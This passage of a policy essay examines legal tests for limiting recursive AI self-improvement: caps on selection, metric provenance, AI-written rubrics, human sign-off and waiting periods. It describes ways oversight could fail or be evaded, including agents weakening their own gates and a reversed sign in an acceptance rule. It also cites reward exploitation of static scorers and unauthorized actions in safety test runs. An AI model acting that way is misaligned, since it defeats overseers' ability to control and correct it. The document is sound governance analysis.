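The gates must stay fixed, because an agent that can change them may have a reason to weaken them. Whatever protects the gates would then need protection too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. Their theorem also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source. The most important limit for a ban is that the theorem is about whether good results on a sample carry over to new cases, so a system could satisfy both gates while learning something harmful very reliably.

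*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) tries to connect the two. It treats human feedback and other safety training as a finite correction signal, and argues that the signal may stop generalizing if an agent's edits increase its capacity without limit. A cap on capacity would then help safety mainly by keeping correction working.

Another approach limits the amount of selection. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. The proposal was motivated by the worry that a system told to make money on the stock market would do so without regard for whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the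 original proposals. Best-of-N selection has a similar limit. If one proposal in a million is harmful, the best of 300 independent proposals is harmful at most 300 times in a million, even if harmful proposals always score highest.

A limit on bits of selection does guarantee something, but how much depends on the share of proposals that are harmful. Nobody knows that share for a language model's code edits, and it may change with every round if winners make later proposals.

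### Why bits are a poor measure of danger

A cap on the number of candidates has worse problems. A search for an image classifier among the 10¹⁸ DARTS architectures has about 60 bits of freedom, while the choice of whether an agent may connect to the internet has only one. A 20-bit cap would forbid the classifier search but allow software to decide whether the agent gets internet access.

Developers could also change the count without changing the search. Eight of the 14 settings in the autoresearch experiments are continuous, so the number of candidates depends on how finely developers round them. Recording each of the eight to three more decimal places adds about 80 bits to the count but makes almost no difference to the trained model.

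Another difficulty is that a language model's proposals are far from uniform. In the space of 14 settings, random search had an average spread of 0.273 per setting, while a language model choosing from the same ranges had a spread of 0.035. The model explored very little of the space, making small adjustments near its starting point, and barely reduced the error.

With code, the same concentration can make a search far more effective than the size of the space suggests. A random 10-kilobyte string is almost never a working program, whereas only 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's trials failed because they ran out of memory. Results also depended heavily on the model. When Ferreira and colleagues used a 0.8-billion-parameter model to edit the code, the error stayed at about 0.991. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family reduced it to 0.9814, and Opus reduced it to 0.9770. The search space was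 the same size in all three cases, so a cap on its size would not have reflected the difference.

Small edits can also have large effects, which a limit on the length of each edit would not prevent. In Ray's Tierra, one flipped bit turned a self-copying program into a parasite. In an AI system, changing one comparison sign could make an acceptance rule keep the worse candidate, and one added line could load a much larger program from elsewhere.

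### Capping the kind of change

A better rule might limit what a search may alter. It could exempt a search that varies only settings listed before the run, but not one that can edit the code that proposes changes, the rule that accepts them or its own resource limits. The DARTS search would pass this test, while the internet switch would fail unless it was on the list, however few bits it involves.

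Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat ordinary hyperparameter search as the special case in which the set of candidates is fixed in advance, and see an additional risk when an agent can modify that set. But a legislature shouldn't adopt their categories unchanged. They class regularization strength, like depth and width, as a choice that changes what the model can represent, so a rule against every such change would again forbid the routine sweep over λ.

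The boundary between settings and programs also needs care. Ferreira and colleagues built their list of 14 settings automatically by collecting named constants from the training code, and one of these is a text setting with six permitted values. If the rule allowed any text, the prompt a coding agent follows to rewrite itself would count as a setting. Requiring the list to spell out the permitted values for text closes this gap, but a developer could still list something dangerous, so someone would still have to read the list.

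Which searches lose the exemption depends on how the rule treats ordinary code. If editing any code is enough to lose it, the Darwin Gödel Machine loses it, but so do the code-editing version of autoresearch and a great deal of routine software optimization. If only editing code that proposes or accepts changes counts, the Darwin Gödel Machine still loses the exemption, because its agents edit the code they will use for later edits. AlphaEvolve's search for better tile sizes then keeps the exemption, even though its result sped up the training of AlphaEvolve's own language model. An inspector would have to check how the result was used after the search to notice that.

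## Tracing where a metric came from

A rule that limits what a search may alter does not show an inspector how the score was chosen. Another proposal is to ask who wrote the metric rather than whether it is fixed. A search would be exempt if a person wrote its metric, but not if the system grades itself by a standard it made. In the three-level worked example, the validation target stays fixed while the validation search runs, but an outer search chose its value. An authorship rule would catch this case, which a rule requiring only a fixed metric might miss.

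### What a provenance record would hold

Metric provenance is the record of who or what wrote a metric, when, from which inputs, and who changed it since. For the rainfall engineer's sweep, it could be as short as this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | The engineer |
| Date and version | 3 March, version 1 |
| Inputs | Last year's readings from 40 rain gauges |
| Later edits | 9 March, version 2: the engineer removed two faulty gauges |
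| Parts generated by AI | A coding assistant wrote the function that averages the errors |

The record should include the inputs because the same formula can rank models differently on different data. For example, removing the two gauges could change which of her nine models has the lowest error.

Software companies already detect tampering with similar records called attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made. In-toto, an open-source framework, provides a format for these statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how reliable they are. A build service compiles a program, computes a hash of the result (a short code that changes if the file changes) and signs a statement linking the hash to the source code. A customer can then recompute the hash and check the signature. An AI developer could do the same for an evaluator and its test data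 before a run, and an inspector could compare the hashes afterwards.

Attestation works less well for the last field in the table. It can show which account added a line of code, but not whether the account's owner composed the line or pasted it from a chatbot. A watermark might help, but a one-line error formula has very little room for one, and anyone can retype the formula. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, defines watermarking as embedding hard-to-remove provenance information in content, including software code, and would have a federal centre develop voluntary guidelines for tracking where content came from.

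### From hand-written evaluators to learned rewards

The simplest case is an evaluator that a person wrote by hand, like the ones AlphaEvolve's users supply. Authorship is already less clear for the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and training fits a second model that gives each answer a score R. A standard way to connect the scores to the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula:

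> chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. People made the comparisons and chose the formula that converts scores into chances, but nobody wrote the scoring function, which consists of a very large number of fitted parameters. A provenance record could list everyone who compared answers and still not explain why one answer scored 2.

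Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, puts people a step further from the metric. They write general principles, and a language model applies them when it criticises or compares answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, put the method at the fixed end of their scale because the same principles apply to every input. But someone who wrote a principle about avoiding harm may never have thought about medication doses, for example, and the model decides what the principle requires when a user asks about them.

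In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 candidate rewards. Reinforcement learning trained a robot on each one, and a fitness function F scored the trained robots. GPT-4 then revised the best reward, using a summary of how each part of it had behaved during training. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, the system tried up to 400 rewards for each task. In one reward, for turning an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 chose a weight of 0.5 for rotation and 0.3 for the fingertips' distance from the object, and subtracted 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast.

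The measure F came with the benchmarks, and for 20 of the 29 tasks it recorded only success or failure. GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 24 of the 29. The average improvement was 52% on Ma and colleagues' normalised scale. An AI wrote the reward that trained the robot, while people wrote the measure used to choose between rewards, so anyone asking who wrote "the metric" still has to say which level they mean.

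### Rubrics written by AI

More recent systems use AI to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. They are useful in areas such as medicine, where a program often can't check whether a long answer is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. A smaller OpenAI model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

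> total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion and one optional criterion. An answer that meets one essential criterion and the important one earns 1.7/3.0, or about 0.57. People chose the weights, one AI wrote the criteria, and another AI decided whether the answer met them.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared AI-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics, this time letting the judge combine the criteria into one score. They trained a model on each kind and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI could see a reference answer while writing them, and 32.0% when it couldn't. The first two results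 are close, but physicians' rubrics had no advantage even on a test with criteria written by physicians. The lower score without reference answers suggests that much of the AI-written rubrics' usefulness came from those answers.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, removed most of the remaining human input. A single language model with 8 billion parameters learns to write both the answers and the rubrics that grade them, while a smaller model, which never changes, applies the rubrics. A rubric earns a reward for separating a better answer from a worse one:

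> 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse one) + 0.3 if the rubric is in the required format

If the judge gives the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, a correctly formatted rubric earns 0.51. No person marks which answer is better. One of the system's rules treats an answer from the current model as better than one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. If training made the model worse for a while, this rule would reward rubrics that led the judge to score the worse answers higher.

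The rubrics became more specific as training went on. One for a geometry problem put 80% of its weight on a criterion that gave the expected answer, 144. That answer is correct, but a wrong one would have trained the model towards the mistake. Across twelve benchmarks, the finished model averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics and 59.7% for one trained with a conventional reward model. Yet that reward model scored 86.4% on a standard test of picking the better answer, while EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model in training learns to exploit a scorer that never adapts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with evolving rubrics beating GPT-4.1's fixed ones by 2.0 points on average and a conventional reward model by 9.5.

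The case for changing metrics over time is therefore partly practical. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), which has a model propose and revise criteria for its own reasoning, argues that fixed rubrics may no longer suit the model as its behaviour changes. Shan and Shao accept that evolving rubrics can adapt, but warn that feedback loops can form and criteria can drift when a model and its rubrics change together.

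AI-written rubrics also still differ from experts'. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that generated medical rubrics capture some of the general intent but miss fine-grained clinical criteria. On HealthBench, EvoLM's rubrics ranked two answers the same way as the experts' rubrics 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its rubrics produce scores that align 9% better with scores from expert-written rubrics than the best rival automatic method's scores do. This is progress among automatic methods, but it doesn't establish that any of them can replace an expert.

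| Metric | What people supplied | What software supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written evaluator | The whole measure | Nothing |
| Reward model | Comparisons between answers | The scoring function |
| AI feedback | General principles | The verdict on each answer |
| Eureka | The measure of success | The reward code |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Instructions and, in one version, weights | Criteria and verdicts |
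| EvoLM | The rule for rewarding rubrics, and the choice of judge | Criteria and verdicts |

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) sorts rubric construction into human, automated and human-in-the-loop. Labels like these are too coarse for a legal record, because "automated" would cover both of the last two rows even though only EvoLM trains a model to write the criteria for its own answers.

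### "Human-defined objectives" in law

Some official definitions of AI have specified that humans define the system's objectives. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress used the same phrase in a 2020 act, and it remains in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401. But in November 2023, the OECD's member countries replaced the phrase in their own definition with "explicit or implicit objectives".

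The OECD explained that a developer may program an objective directly, but that an objective may also be implicit in rules a person wrote, or the system may be able to learn new ones. A self-driving car might follow traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through RLHF. In an explanatory memorandum published in March 2024, the OECD acknowledged that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in their training data (OECD, 2024, as summarised in the OECD's *What is AI?*). Those engineers would have trouble filling in a provenance record honestly.

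The memorandum nevertheless says that the setting of objectives can always be "traced back to a human who originates the AI system development process". This is close to the running premise, which requires only that somebody started the machine. The memorandum also accepts that some AI systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. Both claims can be true, but if they are, tracing is a poor test, because even objectives set by another AI would trace back to a person.

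The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal and concern the tasks the system performs, while the intended purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as the instructions for use. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, and the intended purpose of helping a particular department with its work. A law on metric provenance would need this distinction, because otherwise a developer could document who decided to help the department and leave out who wrote the score for accuracy.

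American drafting is now inconsistent. The U.S. Senate bill from February keeps the 2020 definition of "artificial intelligence", which refers to human-defined objectives, but its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" omits "human-defined" and uses the phrase "a given set of objectives". If a ban on self-improvement relied on the 2020 definition, a company could argue that a system that sets its own objectives isn't artificial intelligence and so isn't covered. A court might reply that every objective eventually traces back to a human, as the OECD's memorandum holds, but then "human-defined" would exclude nothing.

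*Lineage Entries*, Aspen Digital's collection of expert commentaries, presents conflicting views on how to repair the wording. Christine Custis, a computer scientist, uses Constitutional AI to show that people may write principles without defining the objectives themselves, and thinks the 2023 wording seems to capture this. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objects that the same wording removes the developers. If someone asks a system for a sandwich, it may set itself the goal of fetching bread, but a person still defined the overall goal. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law, proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives".

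Walker's wording would work better in the scope of a ban, where "indirect" would help cover agents that set their own subgoals, than in an exemption. An exemption with that wording would exempt EvoLM, whose rubrics are indirectly human-defined because people wrote the rule that rewards them.

### How far back to trace

Suppose the rainfall engineer asks a language model for an error measure, it suggests the average error in millimetres, and she agrees and adds the line to her script. If the language model counts as the author, her sweep loses the exemption, while a colleague who typed the same line without help keeps it, even though both sweeps would pick the same rainfall model. If adopting the line makes her the author, a company could generate 10,000 rubrics and have one employee adopt them all in an afternoon. How closely a person must examine a metric before adopting it is a question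 about approval, which can't be settled by a record of authorship.

She might also write every word herself after asking an AI which of five measures to use. The record would correctly name her as the author but omit the advice that determined her choice. Requiring her to log the advice would help a little, but she could have got the idea from a paper that relied on an AI's advice.

Whoever drafts a rule about where a metric came from has to specify how many steps to trace back, just as the fixed-objective test had to specify a level. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, for example, a score came from an AI judge applying criteria that another AI had written. That second AI worked from the researchers' instructions and, usually, a reference answer. Experts or stronger language models may have written the reference answer, and those models learned from text written mostly by people.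 Tracing the score only as far as the criteria leads to an AI author, but tracing it far enough will always lead to a person.

Human-written metrics can also be poor. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. In the Eureka experiments, the researchers' rewards even had an advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics an AI wrote for each question, because the list missed what particular questions required. A law requiring human-written metrics would sometimes make developers use a worse measure of what they wanted.

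### What an audit can establish

A defender of provenance could accept these objections and reply that an inspector can still audit a metric's history, even though no one can reliably check what the engineer meant by her error measure or how carefully she thought about it. The inspector can check whose key signed version 2, whether the evaluator's hash was the same at the end of the run, and which programs had permission to edit the file. A developer who enters a false author also makes a specific claim that someone may be able to disprove.

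This reply is a persuasive argument for a duty to keep records. Records would help investigators who needed to know which version of a metric was in use when a system went wrong, and they could help enforce a rule that a metric must not change during a run. The reply doesn't support an exemption for every metric that a person has signed, because signing a rubric is weak evidence of having understood it.

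Provenance may be more useful for the narrower question of whether the system under improvement, or an earlier version of it, wrote the standard used to judge it. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote rewards for simulated robots, and training the robots didn't change GPT-4. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, OpenAI's models wrote criteria for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. But in EvoLM, the model that writes the rubrics also learns from them. Whether a system wrote its own standard bears more directly on the feedback loop that a ban is meant to prevent than whether the author is human, and it could often be determined from logs of which model produced which file.

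A rule based on this question would have gaps too. Unless "an earlier version" includes predecessors with different names, a company could have its current model write the rubrics for its next one. Two companies could also have their models write rubrics for each other's successors. Each company's records would then show an outside author, even though both models were helping to shape the models that came after them.

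## Requiring human approval, and where to place it

Logs can show which model wrote a file, but not whether a person looked at it before it went into use. A sign-off rule requires somebody to look. A sign-off is a recorded human decision, and without it a process has to stop or a result has to go unused.

Requiring human approval ends the regress by rule. The fixed-objective test accepts a choice that somebody made once, perhaps months earlier, while a sign-off rule requires a new choice each time the process reaches a specified point. If validation targets required sign-off, the three-level worked example would halt at 1.25 until an engineer had reviewed and approved that number. An inspector would have no reason to ask what lay above the engineer, because the law would treat the engineer's decision as the top level.

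Each approval takes her time. If the outer search tries three targets, she has three decisions to make, and a real search might try thousands. So the rule has to specify which decisions need a person's approval, much as the fixed-objective test had to specify which objective it applied to.

### The Beijing red line

A well-known version of the idea dates from 10 and 11 March 2024, when Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a list of red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* requires that no AI system be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating new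 AI systems of similar or greater abilities, so a developer can't avoid the rule by giving the successor a different name.

Two phrases make the wording stricter than it looks. "Able to" rules out a system that could improve itself alone but has instructions not to. "And assistance" requires a person to contribute something as well as agree.

But the red line doesn't specify how often a person has to approve. Zhang and colleagues approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's run when they launched it, and they assisted by writing its rule for picking parents. If that is enough, one approval covered 80 iterations of agents modifying agents, and the red line requires little more than that a human start the machine. If a person has to approve each new agent, the researchers would have had up to 80 decisions to make. Such vagueness is normal in a statement meant to start international talks, but legislators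 writing a statute would have to choose between these readings.

### Four places for the decision

| What the person approves | What the reviewer sees | How often | What passes between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric | The evaluator's code and test data | Once per run, and again after each revision | Anything that scores well |
| The search space | A list of what the search may alter | Once per run, and again if the list grows | Any combination on the list |
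| Each accepted change | The edit and its score | A few times a day to thousands | Whatever candidates do while the system scores them |
| Each new generation of model | Test results and an account of how the developer built it | Every few weeks or months | Every change made within that generation |

Approving the metric takes little effort and is enough for the rainfall sweep. In a search over programs, it does very little to determine which program is selected, because a vast number of programs can share the top score. It also works badly for a system like EvoLM, which writes new rubrics as it trains. A reviewer would have to approve rubrics continually or approve only the rule that rewards them. If she approved only the rule, she wouldn't see the criterion that gave 144 as the answer to a geometry problem.

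A reviewer learns more about what could go wrong by examining the search space. The 14 settings in the autoresearch experiments fit on a page, and a reviewer could remove any of them. But if the search space is listed only as "the training code", approving it allows almost any change.

Human approval of each accepted change was feasible for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 80 iterations in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day. But a candidate has to run before it gets a score, and it can do damage while it runs. In late July, 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs included unauthorized actions, 19 in all, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Approval of the final result would have come too late to prevent any of these actions.

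Small changes can also add up. Suppose a reviewer accepts any edit that lowers a safety score by no more than 1%, reasonably, because a drop that small is within the noise. After 69 edits that each lower it by the full 1%, the score has halved, though no single edit gave her a reason to refuse. Someone who compared the first version with the last would notice the drop at once.

That is an argument for approving whole generations, where the reviewer looks at the finished system. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model stayed frozen while the code around it changed, so a rule about new models would never have applied to it. "Generation" would have to cover new versions of an agent's code as well as newly trained models. Even then, a reviewer of the next Gemini model would see Google's tile-size search only if somebody had listed its 1% reduction in training time among AI's contributions.

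### What people decide inside AI companies now

AI research agents, which are language models that write training code and run experiments on other models, don't fit the earlier diagrams neatly. Their candidates may be code, data or ideas for experiments, and the measure can change with every task. In one task Anthropic has described, Claude made the code that trains a small model about 52 times faster, while an experienced researcher typically made it about four times faster in several hours, according to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*. The article also reports that the models do well once a person has set the goal but worse on more abstract requests. Anthropic regards this weakness as the main barrier to a system that could build its own successor.

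Anthropic published figures for its whole research operation in September. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from practically none in February. Leading a task here means carrying it out from start to finish, under supervision, on a simple human instruction. Anthropic said that Claude never works fully autonomously, and that about 30,000 agents do research and engineering for the company.

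These are the company's own figures. Claude did the first round of rating, using a grading scheme from an outside AI company, and people then checked the results. The share could be too high or too low. Even if it is accurate, it shows that requiring people to approve the objective would achieve little. Every task that Claude led began with a human instruction, so such a rule would already be satisfied, and it would still be satisfied if the share rose to 100%.

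METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR found that people remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

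METR's report is better evidence than the index, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, as Infobae notes. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His point is fair, and it also applies to approval, because whoever approves a new generation needs to see the evidence that a company has most reason to keep confidential.

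### Counting the work that nobody reviewed

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced in August, would leave decisions about human approval to the developer. Evaluators at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would ask the developer for figures on work done without human review, and could ask how it estimated them, MeriTalk reports. Before a frontier model's release, they would also test directly whether it can do AI research by itself.

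The request for methods matters more than the request for numbers. One company might count a change as reviewed if an engineer read every line, and another if she only clicked a button. Their percentages would not be comparable, but an evaluator who knew the methods could see why.

Harrigan's office says that taking part in the evaluations would remain voluntary and the bill creates no new mandates for companies. A developer with something embarrassing to reveal could therefore decline to be evaluated. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has also called for reports on how much of the development loop companies have automated,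 according to the blogger thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*. A rule requiring human approval would first need disclosure of this kind, because a regulator can't sensibly decide where to require approval without knowing which steps people no longer check.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 30,000 agents produces one change a day and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change. The reviews would take 7,500 hours, which is a full day's work for about 940 people. A company could hire that many people, but it would struggle to find enough who understand large-scale model training well enough to spot a subtle problem in 15 minutes. It would need twice as many if each agent made two changes a day.

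Code reviewers already face this pressure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day checking a colleague's code and the colleague now produces eight times as much, she can either spend eight hours a day on it or give each line an eighth of the time.

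Reviewers also get used to approving changes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it, and a long run of good suggestions makes accepting the next one seem sensible. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful and each review takes 15 minutes. A reviewer gets through 32 changes a day, so she meets a harmful one about once every six weeks. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.9% of the time, and her records would look almost the same as a careful colleague's.

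Sampling a random 1% of the day's 30,000 changes leaves 300 to check, which about ten people can do. If 100 of the 30,000 share a fault, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and over five such days the chance is above 99%. A single harmful change has only a 1% chance of being sampled. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting faults that a model repeats, but close to useless for catching one reversed comparison sign in an acceptance rule.

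Software can do some of the checking. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry", and recommends public, standardised testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks. He points to an OpenAI system whose new mathematical results came with proofs that others could check independently. Likewise, a program can confirm that a new tile-size rule still multiplies matrices correctly and runs faster, but no existing program can confirm that a new training method leaves the successor as easy to supervise as its predecessor.

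Another AI model could make the remaining judgements, and it may well catch more errors than a tired person would. But a model that approves changes is an evaluator, and someone has to decide which model to use, what instructions to give it and when to replace it. If those choices count as the human sign-off, the law is again accepting one human decision above many layers of automated ones.

### A waiting period without a decision

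Amodei's proposal of 30 November relies on a waiting period instead of sign-offs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

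Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to develop later models, except for safety work. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay prevents the immediate use of a new model to develop its successor.

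A fixed wait has the advantage of restraining a fast loop more than a slow one. If a company trains a new model every year, a 90-day wait leaves nine months in which the latest model can help. If it trains one every three months, the latest model can't help with the next one at all, and the company has to use an older model instead.

Anthropic's recent schedule illustrates the difference between the two lengths. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If all three advanced the frontier, the July model could have been used to help develop later models by mid-August at the latest under the 14-day rule, in time for at least the last of the three. A 90-day rule would have delayed that use until some time between the end of September and the end of October, when the last model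 was finished or nearly so.

But when the 14 days are up, the model goes into use even if nobody has learned anything about it. If nobody responds, a waiting period lets the process continue, whereas a sign-off requirement stops it. Even a 90-day wait could end without a decision, though people could also use the time to make a well-informed one.

Other parts of the package do involve decisions. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, and the essay calls for mandatory outside testing that could block releases. Release is a late point to intervene, because a model may help build its successor inside the company for months without ever reaching a customer. Common Dreams describes the proposed risk assessments as also covering internal deployment, the part most directly relevant to self-improvement.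 An officer employed by the developer also has a conflict of interest, since US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and a refusal could erase most of the company's lead.

### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from its present rate, Common Dreams reports. He seems to be right about the waiting periods by themselves, because older models and human researchers keep working during them. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build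 powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. His critics deny that companies can build it safely, so that reason won't persuade them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case regulation could let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the objection applies to any sign-off, because even a reviewer with unlimited time and full access would be guessing. A ban has part of the same problem, since a regulator has to recognise which systems are too powerful. But when the regulator can't tell, a ban stops the project, while an approval scheme may well let it proceed.

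The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they are good enough, and expects that a company could easily game them. He also writes that embedded evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worries about the regulator instead. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

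Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, starts from the opposite concern. It warns against policies that treat all use of AI to improve AI as a sickness, although the practice is old in the field. But it also supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A person who approves 32 changes a day without understanding them is in control only in name, so the essay's argument and Westover and Sheffield's both count against this kind of approval.

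### Fewer approvals with better information

If people can't review every change properly, it is better to ask them for fewer decisions and give each one more support. A sensible place to require approval is just before a changed system starts helping to build the next one. Sweeps over a fixed list of settings would not need approval, but before a new research agent started work, a named person outside the team that built it would have to study and approve it.

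Even then, there would be too many changes to review each one closely. Suppose 50 reviewers work full time through a 60-day wait, for a total of about 17,200 hours. At 30,000 changes a day, a three-month generation contains 2.7 million changes, so they would have 23 seconds for each. They would have to spend their time on the finished system and a sample of the changes. They should also compare the system with versions from several generations back, because a slow decline may not show up in a comparison with the previous version. And they would need to know which of their evidence came from the model they were judging.

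Approving whole generations instead of single edits means fewer decisions, but it makes each mistake more serious. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a generation lets through millions of edits, along with whatever that generation goes on to build. This is a reason to let reviewers extend the wait, and to make refusal the default when they can't reach a view. Approving generations would not be worthwhile if the approvals became a formality, but 15-minute reviews would probably become one sooner.

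Someone also has to judge when a decision on approval is due. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. According to Hyperdimensional, the company said in a filing before its stock-market debut that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside METR's report and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two readings place the crossing only a little apart in time, but with a new model every month or two, that gap could span a whole model generation. If a law left this judgement to the developer, the developer could postpone the sign-off by deciding that progress had not yet accelerated dramatically.

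## Rules that do not mention objectives, and all the tests applied to six systems

Every test so far requires an inspector to understand the system's design. She has to find the rule for accepting changes, work out what the search can write to, and sometimes learn who wrote the metric. The developer knows all of this far better than she does and has a reason to describe it favourably.

One could argue for replacing the fixed-objective test with something easier to observe. An inspector can count chips and hours without knowing what any level of a stack is for, and a developer who rewrites an inner objective as a constraint still needs the chips. People fear a system too powerful to control or progress too fast to supervise, rather than machine-chosen objectives for their own sake, and a law could refer to those dangers directly. We would also lose little by giving up the test, because without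 a named level it puts the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, in the same class as nine runs of a rainfall model.

### Computing power

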